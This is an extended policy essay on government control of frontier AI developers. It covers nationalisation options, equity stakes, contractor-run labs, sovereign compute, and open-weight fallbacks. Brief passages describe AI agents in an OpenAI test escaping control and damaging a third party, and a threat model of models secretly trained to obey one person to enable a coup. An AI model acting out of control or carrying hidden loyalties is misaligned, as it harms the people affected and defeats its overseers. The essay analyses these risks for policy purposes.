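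In all of these cases, the relationship lasted at least as long as the terms the two sides agreed on. Dependence brought the NSA back to Anthropic, but it did not protect the restrictions in the Pentagon's contract. A developer therefore can't rely on being useful to make its limits last. None of the 2026 bargains has been through a change of president yet.

### A comfortable bargain at the public's expense

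In the repeated game, the stability of cooperation depends only on the payoffs to the ministry and the developer. Suppose each gains 10 a year from cooperating, while the public loses 30. The weight they must place on next year for cooperation to last is still 0.71. The bargain is just as stable as one that harms nobody, although it makes the country worse off.

In the East India Company's bargain with the British state, the state and the Company's shareholders both protected their own interests at the expense of Indian taxpayers, who had no vote. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal by most estimates. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal, reported in 1772 that the Company had collected more revenue after the famine than before it. When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, which Indian taxpayers funded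 until 1874.

In a recent example, between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of more than 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number sellers had requested, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Four of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links. Nearly 580,000 of the chips came from Nvidia under a policy that gave the government a share of the revenue through a 25% tariff, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which cites The Washington Post. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the government's share would be about $4.4 billion.

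A government with a financial interest in a sale is a less reliable judge of whether the sale is safe. In the chip sales, the seller would get a market and the government would get tariff revenue, while the public would bear any risk to its security. This may not have been a bad bargain, however. The department says it imposed strict conditions, it is unclear how many chips the sellers shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. The tariff revenue also goes to the Treasury, which spends it on the public's behalf.

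Frontier developers and officials could make similar trades. A developer might drop its objections to surveillance in return for a quick release review, or officials might overlook an accident at a company whose model they need. There is no public evidence of such a deal, and the open disputes between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 suggest that those two, at least, did not have one. But Premium Times warned that if companies lose contracts for holding firm and win them by compromising, the market will favour those willing to make concessions. After a few years the government might have only agreeable suppliers, and the public would hear about fewer disputes.

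The export programme gives developers another reason to stay on good terms with the government. Axios reports that the Commerce Department chose not to rank proposals with a set scoring system and asked applicants to explain how they would advance the national interest. The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme within Commerce, says the secretary makes the final decision. Officials need some freedom to judge such varied proposals, but a company that hopes for their help may hesitate to criticise them.

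Bargains like these are easier to keep when outsiders don't know the terms. The public learned about the chip approvals because a law allows the House Foreign Affairs Committee to disclose export information when secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee used that power in November and planned hearings with Lutnick for December. Congress could give its committees a similar power over AI contracts and release reviews, so a newspaper would not have to sue for pages the government has blacked out.

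## Would state control work better?

Private bargains between officials and developers would matter less if elected leaders openly made the final decisions about frontier models. That could mean anything from compulsory testing to a government takeover, and people often call all of it "nationalisation".

### From testing to takeover

Paul Triolo, an analyst of US and Chinese technology policy, described four degrees of state control in The Cairo Review in June 2026. He expects the US government to move through them gradually and to consider a takeover only after a crisis or after the milder ones have failed.

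| Stage | What officials can do | How far the United States had got by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | See test results, large computing clusters and accidents | Developers submit models for testing, officially by choice |
| Conditional permission | Decide which models come out and who may use them | The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, and officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers |
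| Operational integration | Direct some of a company's work and have priority on its capacity | Anthropic engineers adapted Mythos at the NSA |
| Hard nationalisation | Own or run the developer | Nothing |

The government has not taken these stages in order. A 2023 Biden administration order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. So officials could stop a product in June 2026 but had no reliable way to learn about the OpenAI test that got out of control a month later.

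Triolo named four things that could push Washington towards the later stages: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major development that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. The first three had arguably happened by December. The government responded with classified tests, requests and a one-page accord, which supports Triolo's view that a takeover is still unlikely.

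Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted much of this in 2024, when they described "soft nationalization". They expected the government to gain control by combining many separate measures as its security worries grew. They thought a full takeover was unlikely because American officials prefer private competition, and because the companies were enormous and would fight it in court and in Congress.

They listed thirteen kinds of measure. The government has since used several of them, at least briefly:

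- It has tested models before release and delayed some of them.
- It has restricted who may use a model, by nationality in Anthropic's case and company by company in OpenAI's.
- It has brought developers' staff into intelligence work.
- It has asked companies to limit research, as the NSA did with cryptography.

Other measures on the list remain proposals or ideas. The government does not manage any developer's day-to-day work, decide how it divides its computing power, or require security clearances for its ordinary research staff. It also owns no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, though Trump has considered taking a stake.

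Cheng and Katzke's forecast has held up well for two years, but their reasons against a takeover depend on officials seeing AI as a normal industry. A president who believed a company was about to build something that could overpower the state would care much less about its shareholders.

### What a seizure would require

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress to seize private property, and that Truman had neither. Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power in 1947 but decided not to.

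A president who seized a frontier developer by decree would probably lose in court for the same reason. But officials might have had the model for weeks by the time the judges ruled, and a court can return a steel mill much more easily than it can undo the copying of a model's weights.

Congress could authorise the government to control AI companies temporarily without buying them, as it did with railways. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until 1920. The owners kept their property and received compensation based on past earnings.

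Buying the frontier developers would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means the market price. OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in early December 2026, and Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian report based on the Financial Times. At those prices, the two companies together would cost more than two and a half times the Pentagon's annual budget. Much of that price reflects profits investors expect from future models, which the government would get only if the researchers stayed.

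### Laboratories that contractors run

The United States has long used a different arrangement for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, but a contractor hires the scientists and manages the work. The University of California was the sole contractor from 1943 to 2006. Since 2018 the contractor has been Triad, a partnership of that university, Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle.

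This arrangement deals with two problems in the government's relationship with AI developers. The laboratory can pay its scientists more than ordinary government pay scales allow, because they are not civil servants. The government can also change contractors without starting again, because it owns the buildings and the designs, and most of the staff stay. A contractor that objected to a lawful use of a weapon design would therefore have very little power to prevent it.

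A government-owned AI laboratory would own its weights and data centre. Hiring would be harder than at Los Alamos, because nuclear weapons designers have few other possible employers, whereas AI researchers can join companies that offer shares. Funding would also be slow, because federal agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the money becomes available.

A more modest laboratory could license a developer's model and adapt it for classified work. It would need far fewer chips, and its staff would learn to judge a developer's claims, but the government would still depend on the developer for the next model.

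### A project shared with allies

Several governments could also build frontier models together. In a January 2026 note for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively argued that such a project is feasible and desirable. The note is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought describes as closer to work in progress than to finished research.

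One precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications network. A private American company, Comsat, managed the network and at first held about 61% of the votes. That was enough to block any decision, but important ones also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5%.

Britain would gain a lot from a similar arrangement for AI, since it now gets Mythos only with the consent of an American company and the American government. The United States would gain money and perhaps researchers, but it would have to share decisions it can now make alone. Including more countries would also give more people access to the weights.

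### A stake in the companies

Officials in 2026 talked more about the government taking shares in AI developers than about any of these options. The precedent is the US government's purchase of 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

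The deal does contain one way to influence the company. BetaNews' *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel* reports that the government may buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's shares have since risen far above $20, so selling that business would cost its other shareholders a lot. The government could ask an AI developer for a similar option that would apply if the company sold control to a foreign buyer.

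By late October 2026 the government's Intel stake was worth roughly $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. The government had announced 43 deals involving shares or options to buy them, some on a legal basis that hasn't been tested in court. It lost about $10 billion on a similar investment, its earlier stake in General Motors.

OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar proposal, under which every leading American developer would give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. In July the talks were at a very early stage, and Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump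 administration as its latest investor* reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Around the start of October, TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. His bill, introduced on June 18, would make companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

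Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could come from one party, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, notes that the commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, which looks nearly impossible for a company that has built its models into its search engine. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

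The possible arrangements would give the government very different amounts of control:

| Arrangement | Who would own the weights? | Who would decide on a release? | Who could still refuse a use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% stake, as OpenAI proposes | The developer | The developer, under the same government pressure as now | The developer |
| 50% stake, as Sanders proposes | The developer | The board, where the commission could block decisions | The developer, if its board agreed |
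| Project with allies | The project | Member governments, by vote | Any group of members with enough votes |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The government | The government | Individual staff, by resigning |
| Takeover | The government | The government | Individual staff, by resigning |

A 5% stake would add almost no control, because export rules already give the government much more power than 5% of the votes would. It would mainly give officials a financial interest in the developer. If holding back a dangerous model reduced a developer's value by $50 billion, the public would lose $2.5 billion on a 5% stake and $25 billion on a 50% stake.

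Even the larger sum is small compared with the damage a dangerous model could do, but officials would see the loss at once and could only guess at the harm they had prevented. Trump has already cited Intel's gains as a sign that he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). If the government held shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would also have a reason to treat the two differently. Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce that problem.

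*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls a public stake in companies that lose this much money "a bailout in a blazer". That would be fair if the government paid for the shares, as it did with Intel. A company that gives its shares away gets no cash, though it may hope for favours. If the aim is only to share the profits, an ordinary tax would do so without making the regulator a shareholder.

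With half of the votes, the government's commission could block any decision that needed a majority. It would usually win other votes too, because the remaining shareholders would seldom all oppose it. But shareholders and directors act slowly. A commission that met monthly would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July unless it had already hired people to watch the company's tests. Its independence would also depend on the president, who dismissed a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025.

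### What would improve

Democratic authority is the best reason for state control. Anthropic's leaders decided by themselves who could use Mythos in April 2026, and no voter could remove them for deciding badly. A government that owned the model would at least have to defend its choices at elections.

Voters can hold the government accountable for its choices about AI only if they know what those choices are. The administration classified its framework for testing models and blacked out much of its AI contracts, and a government laboratory could be even more secretive. Sanders's bill is better than a takeover in this respect because it would write the commissioners' goals into law.

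State control would also end disputes like the one over "any lawful use". If the Pentagon had owned Claude, Emil Michael could have changed the terms without three months of emails. But Dario Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and changing its owner would not make it more reliable. Officials would still need engineers to warn them about such problems, and a superior could overrule a government engineer without anyone outside the government hearing about it.

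Security is a more practical argument for state control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that a single government project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw directly on the intelligence agencies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) But a single project would also be a more attractive target, and the government could instead provide or require strong security at several private companies.

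The state's record on security is mixed. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had obtained from the NSA. Within weeks, attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The NSA might also fail to protect a model's weights.

A single project might also have less reason to rush. When Anthropic delayed training to improve its security, it gave its competitors time to catch up. Teams inside one project would have less to fear from each other, though China would still be a competitor. Forethought points out that companies sometimes also compete on safety, for example by looking for faults in each other's products.

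### Slower research and weaker checks

Combining the five largest American developers would pool their computing power, which at the end of 2025 equaled that of about 6.1 million H100 chips, more than three and a half times what OpenAI had alone. However, much of that computing power is used to serve customers, and Forethought expects bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to cancel out at least some of the advantage.

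Staff might leave as well. In 2018, Google's employees forced the company out of Project Maven while keeping their jobs. In a government project, those who objected to military work would have to resign or stay quiet. A war might persuade more of them to stay, as it did in the Manhattan Project, but relying on that would be a big risk for the government.

A government that builds frontier models also has to check its own work. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission largely for this reason, but it left the weapons sites outside the new regulator's control, and the Energy Department still sets most of their safety rules. An independent board created in 1988 can make recommendations about these sites, but it can't order the department to act.

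State control can go wrong, as it did at Rocky Flats, a government plant near Denver where the company Rockwell made plutonium bomb parts for the Energy Department. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for environmental crimes, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $18.5 million. One part of the government was able to investigate a site that another part owned, but only after years of pollution, and with the help of existing hazardous waste laws. There are few laws of that kind for frontier AI.

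### One project and the danger of a coup

Forethought mainly worries that a single project would concentrate too much power. When there are several developers, each has the skill to notice misconduct by the others and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with each other, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project could keep its best model to itself and would work closely with one president.

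Forethought thinks that, at worst, a small group could use a state-controlled AI project to take over the country. The group might train the model to secretly obey one person, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also written for Forethought, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, adds that people who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader with enough capable AI systems could use them to replace these helpers, and the systems would never refuse.

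A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance may frustrate an elected government, but its refusal would also obstruct a leader who wanted to stop holding elections. If officials took away companies' power to refuse, they would need another protection, such as models that refuse unlawful orders from anyone and auditors who can check those models for hidden loyalties.

A government could write rules to limit a single project's power, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that this would be enough. Competing companies must offer good products to survive, whereas a project that followed such rules only because of government policy could drop them when the policy changed.

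The think tank calls the question very unclear but guesses that merging the developers would probably do more harm than good. It compares one project with several, rather than public control with private. A government that took over only Anthropic would leave four large competitors. A private company far ahead of its rivals would pose much the same dangers as a state monopoly, including the risk that its chief executive might plan a coup.

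### When should a government own instead of buy?

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Hart, Shleifer and Vishny modeled when a government should provide a service itself. They assumed that no contract can cover everything the buyer cares about, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

The manager of the service can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), in ways the contract can't prevent. Improvements are worth q(i). After subtracting the effort, society gains

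c(e) − b(e) + q(i) − e − i.

A private owner can cut costs without asking and keeps all the savings. To get more money for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and the two split its value equally. The owner therefore tries to maximise

c(e) + ½q(i) − e − i.

This formula omits the damage to quality, b(e), so the owner cuts costs too much. The owner also improves quality too little, because half of the benefit goes to the government.

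A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and still use part of the idea. Let λ be the share of the idea's value that would be lost without the manager, who then gets half of that share and tries to maximise

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + q(i)] − e − i.

This manager takes the damage into account but has little reason to try anything new. Suppose a cost cut takes effort worth 10, saves 30 and does damage worth 25, while an improvement takes effort worth 10 and is worth 30.

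| | Private owner | Public manager who is easy to replace (λ = ½) | Public manager nobody can replace (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's gain from the cost cut | 20 | −8.75 | −7.5 |
| Manager's gain from the improvement | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| What the manager does | Both | Neither | Only the improvement |
| Society's gain | 15 | 0 | 20 |

If no improvement were possible, the private owner would still cut costs and leave society 5 worse off, while either public manager would do nothing, which would be better for society. In the model, private companies therefore do better when there is a lot to invent, and the state does better when hidden cost cutting causes serious damage. Hart and colleagues thought a government should run its own armed forces and foreign policy but could leave weapons production and rubbish collection to companies.

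Frontier AI involves both kinds of work. Training offers enormous room for improvement, which is a strong reason to leave it to competing companies. Developers also have millions of other customers who pay for better AI, so they have more reason to innovate than the private owner in the economic model, who can sell only to the government. Deciding whom to watch or attack is much more like running an army, and on this reasoning the state should do that itself.

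Dangerous tests are harder to fit into Hart and colleagues' model. When OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue on June 27, the company saved time and Hugging Face bore much of the damage. The model represents such damage as b(e), the loss of quality from cutting costs. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, because otherwise the government would pay the owner not to make it. But the government can't pay a company to stop a test it doesn't know about. Compulsory reporting and a right to halt tests would address this problem more directly than buying the company would.

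In the model, researchers who are hard to replace would work well for a government too, because they have more bargaining power (see the last column of the table). This weakens the objection to state control based on scarce talent, but it holds only if the government can pay these researchers what they bargain for. Civil-service pay scales would prevent that, but a contractor-run laboratory might be able to pay enough.

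*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* gives a different reason why public managers try less hard. Managers who expect the government to cover their losses have little reason to be efficient, whether or not anyone could replace them. Those running a national AI laboratory might well expect a bailout, and so might those running a private developer that intelligence agencies can't do without. If the private developer did expect one, private ownership would lose some of its advantage.

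The model also assumes that officials care about the damage. If a defence ministry wants a surveillance tool and doesn't care how the tool affects the public, owning the developer would only make it easier to get. The argument for ownership is therefore weakest where the government is most likely to cause the harm.

### How China controls companies it doesn't own

China's government could take over a developer far more easily than the American government could, but it has mostly chosen not to. Triolo calls its approach "state steering". Companies must register their models and pass security reviews, and they receive informal instructions from officials and the Communist Party. The state also decides which projects get public computing power and is a large customer.

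Beijing exerts much of this control through infrastructure. It is pushing large state-owned companies to build more computing capacity, and its latest five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring them. A private developer that relies on that capacity has good reason to follow official priorities, even if the state owns none of its shares.

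Triolo thinks Beijing would consider tougher measures if a vital company resisted guidance, a model caused a disaster or political unrest, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, he expects Beijing to start with stricter licences and direct instructions, and to seize a company only if those failed. He thinks the main danger is that too much steering could gradually drive away the people and ideas that made the companies useful.

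It is hard to tell how well China's approach works. Its best open-weight models trail the best closed models, but US export controls also limit the chips Chinese developers can buy. China's example shows that a state can make the final decision without owning the companies. It is much less useful as evidence about democratic control, because Chinese voters can't remove the officials who steer the companies.

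If the American government copied these methods, it could also lose customers abroad. Foreign companies and ministries saw Washington make Anthropic's models unavailable in June. Triolo expects such episodes to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive to them, since American officials cannot switch off a copy running on a customer's own computers.

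## Could governments and developers do without each other?

Most governments couldn't take over a frontier developer because none is based in their country. They depend on a foreign company and on the government that regulates it, which showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off their access.

### What the June withdrawal did abroad

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the Commerce Department's directive, British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had begun to use, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Customers who used the models through a large cloud platform also lost access, because the directive bound Anthropic no matter who delivered the service.

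The immediate damage was probably small. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a note by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working. An order that covered every Claude model would have done far more harm.

Customers had almost no legal remedy. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, which ConductAtlas excerpts, the company can suspend its service when the law forbids providing it, and is not liable for any resulting losses. Mishcon de Reya says most AI providers' contracts allow something similar. Subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14 could get a partial refund if they cancelled by June 20, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026).

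Diplomacy achieved little more. Keir Starmer's government asked the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". American officials indicated that they would rather lift the restrictions for everyone than for one ally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They did so two weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, then lost that access within days. At the G7 summit, President Macron of France led talks on giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). But the first organisations to regain access to Mythos, on June 26, were all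 American.

A state can also lose access without any order from Washington. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Security Institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cyber security agency didn't have 5.1 either, and had just begun testing Mythos 5 after months of talks.

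### Running a model is much cheaper than training one

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued that dependent states are wrong to ask for their own frontier model. They distinguish training a model from inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Almost any state can afford computers for inference and people to check the models it runs, but the rising cost of frontier training puts it out of reach for nearly all of them.

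Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. Better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, so in two years a state could train an equally good model for about $125 million. But the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, the leading companies would be spending about $12 billion on a run by then. A determined state can therefore always build a model as good as the leaders' older ones, but matching their newest would require far more money. Growth in training costs may be slowing, which would narrow the gap in spending, but the state would also need researchers whom the leading companies pay very well.

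Woodward and Rogoyski list what a state without a frontier developer could have instead. Their costs are rough orders of magnitude:

| What the state would have | Approximate cost | What it would protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers for running models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cutting off access |
| Control of its data, and legal power to audit models | Modest, mainly for legal work and institutions | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
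| An open-weight model adapted to its language and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Companies ignoring a small market |
| People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying models it can't judge |

### What Britain is buying

Britain has strong AI researchers but no frontier developer of its own. DeepMind began in London, but Alphabet owns it, and Woodward and Rogoyski count its best models as American.

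The UK government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030. In the year after January 2025, public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations a second), mostly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. A separate £1.1 billion hardware plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, due in 2030. Running at full speed, all of the current public capacity would take at least 55 days to pass California's computing threshold for a frontier model, and nobody else could use the machines during that time. OpenAI's chips could in principle do the same amount of computing in under a day.

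Isambard-AI also uses far less electricity than a frontier training cluster. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts and costs $3 billion to $5 billion. In April OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project, partly because industrial energy costs four times as much in Britain as in Texas, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*.

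The government also launched a £500 million fund for British AI companies in April 2026 and announced another £140 million in its October budget, according to the think tank IPPR's report *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*. Together, these would pay for about eight days of Anthropic's computing at its late-2026 rate.

Cosine, one of the companies the programme supports, is training a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch on Isambard-AI, using its own data. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that BAE Systems, BT, Lloyds and others agreed to help design it, and that Cosine wanted it ready by the end of the year. Cosine calls the model "frontier", but a model trained on a 5-megawatt machine is unlikely to match Mythos. Lumen Sovereign could still be useful for reviewing legal documents or investigating suspicious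 payments, because a bank could run it entirely on its own computers.

The government's science advisers have suggested a more public version, in which Britain would keep its access to the best foreign models while exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). Such a model could keep public services running during an interruption, and ministers would have to answer for how it behaved, but it wouldn't replace what Britain's cyber defenders lost in June.

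Heavy spending on AI doesn't necessarily make a government independent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight models. But it still uses American chips, and it accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

### Several layers of protection

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy, so that a withdrawal of access would weaken a country's defences without removing them. Important organisations would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. They would also keep an open-weight model on their own machines and regularly practise switching to it. Governments would share computing with their neighbours, train more specialists and keep paying for ordinary security. Most AI-assisted attacks still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords, so a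 poor country almost certainly gets more protection from a pound spent fixing those than from a pound spent training a model.

The advice about different countries matters because having two American suppliers protects a customer from a dispute with one company, but much less from the US government. A British firm that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in late June would have found GPT‑5.6 limited to about 20 companies, also at the US government's request.

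Governments would also negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, but such promises are hard to make credible. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo. Avoiding dependence in AI would require Europe to keep spending, because a frontier model would need an expensive successor within months, whereas navigation satellites stay useful for years.

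A promise is more credible if whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. IPPR finds that Britain's strengths, such as chip design, give it little bargaining power, and proposes an alliance of middle powers that would negotiate together. Some countries have much more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacturing. The alliance would be an example of Emerson's union of weaker parties, and Washington could split it, as unions are often split, by offering one member a private deal. Some experts think Britain's freedom to make such deals is one of the main advantages of having left the EU.

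The June withdrawal may not be repeated, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and the Commerce Department now promotes American AI exports. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. A country can justify spending a few hundred million dollars on a fallback without knowing whether another withdrawal will happen.

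### Could an open-weight model replace a closed one?

A fallback is useful only if it performs well enough. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot later released the weights, so other organisations can run the model on their own computers, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

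*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can make the target run any instructions. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

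| | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, which reached step 11 on average. The closed models probably performed better in the test than they would for customers, because the testers had turned off their outer safeguards. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders and its designers had deliberately left a route in.

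These tests measure how well a model can attack systems, but a hospital's security staff mostly sort alerts, review code and decide which patches to install first. A model somewhat behind the frontier can help with all of that. An agency that has to find serious flaws before a foreign spy service does would lose much more than a hospital without Mythos.

Open models, the fallback that America's allies are counting on, are improving. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's institute found that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks shrank in 2026. But the fallback may be less independent of American developers than it looks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's weakness on the hardest tasks. If Chinese developers do rely on copying American models, stopping the copying would also weaken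 the allies' fallback.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run one copy of Kimi K3. At an assumed $30,000 each, 64 chips would cost about $1.9 million, which is little for a ministry but a lot for a small firm. Many smaller users would have to rent computing power, often from an American cloud company.

### Dependence on a Chinese developer

Much like the Pentagon with its copy of Claude, a ministry with its own copy of Kimi K3 would be safe from a shutdown but would depend on others for the next version. Beijing could tell Chinese companies to stop publishing their models. The ministry would also have to look for hidden faults in a model whose training it didn't see.

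In the tests, Kimi's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. That would equally suit a defence ministry that objects to suppliers' restrictions and a criminal with a copy of the weights.

China wants these customers. In July President Xi promised AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that Washington helped China by making European and Asian customers look for less erratic suppliers.

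American policy could also limit access to the Chinese models. After reports that month that Washington might restrict them, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and a group representing 179 startup founders and companies objected, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. If allies had to follow such a restriction, their access to both their usual supplier and their fallback would depend on American policy. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, since a website that offers a model can close as easily as an American developer can suspend its service.

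### What would public capacity change in the United States?

The United States could pay for a frontier model of its own, though it would struggle to hire the researchers. Its current policy is to buy from more suppliers. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from varied suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. According to Chatham House, the memorandum also directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Using more suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one company, but it still depends on the industry.

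Smaller investments could improve the government's bargaining position even if it never trained a frontier model. Suppose a developer's newest model is worth 100 a year to an agency, and the agency's best alternative is worth 40. A deal creates a gain of 60. If the two sides split it equally, the developer gets 30, in money or in restrictions it wants. If public systems raised the value of the alternative to 70, the developer would get only 15. The agency would save 15 a year, so spending 10 a year on those systems would be worthwhile even if it never used them.

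Government-run data systems would probably help most. Toh and Mullins note that the military sometimes relies so heavily on one vendor that it can hardly consider a better or safer product. If it ran its own data systems, it could change models without rebuilding everything around them. Reserve computing capacity would let it keep an older or open-weight model running during a dispute. Evaluators could tell officials how good that model was, so officials wouldn't have to rely on a seller's claims.

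As in the repeated game, a good alternative also makes breaking promises more tempting. Public capacity would have made it easier for the Pentagon to part with Anthropic peacefully, but also to demand that Anthropic drop its limits. Evaluators pose less of this risk, because a ministry that understands a model's faults has better reasons to respect some of its developer's limits.

### Could a developer leave the state behind?

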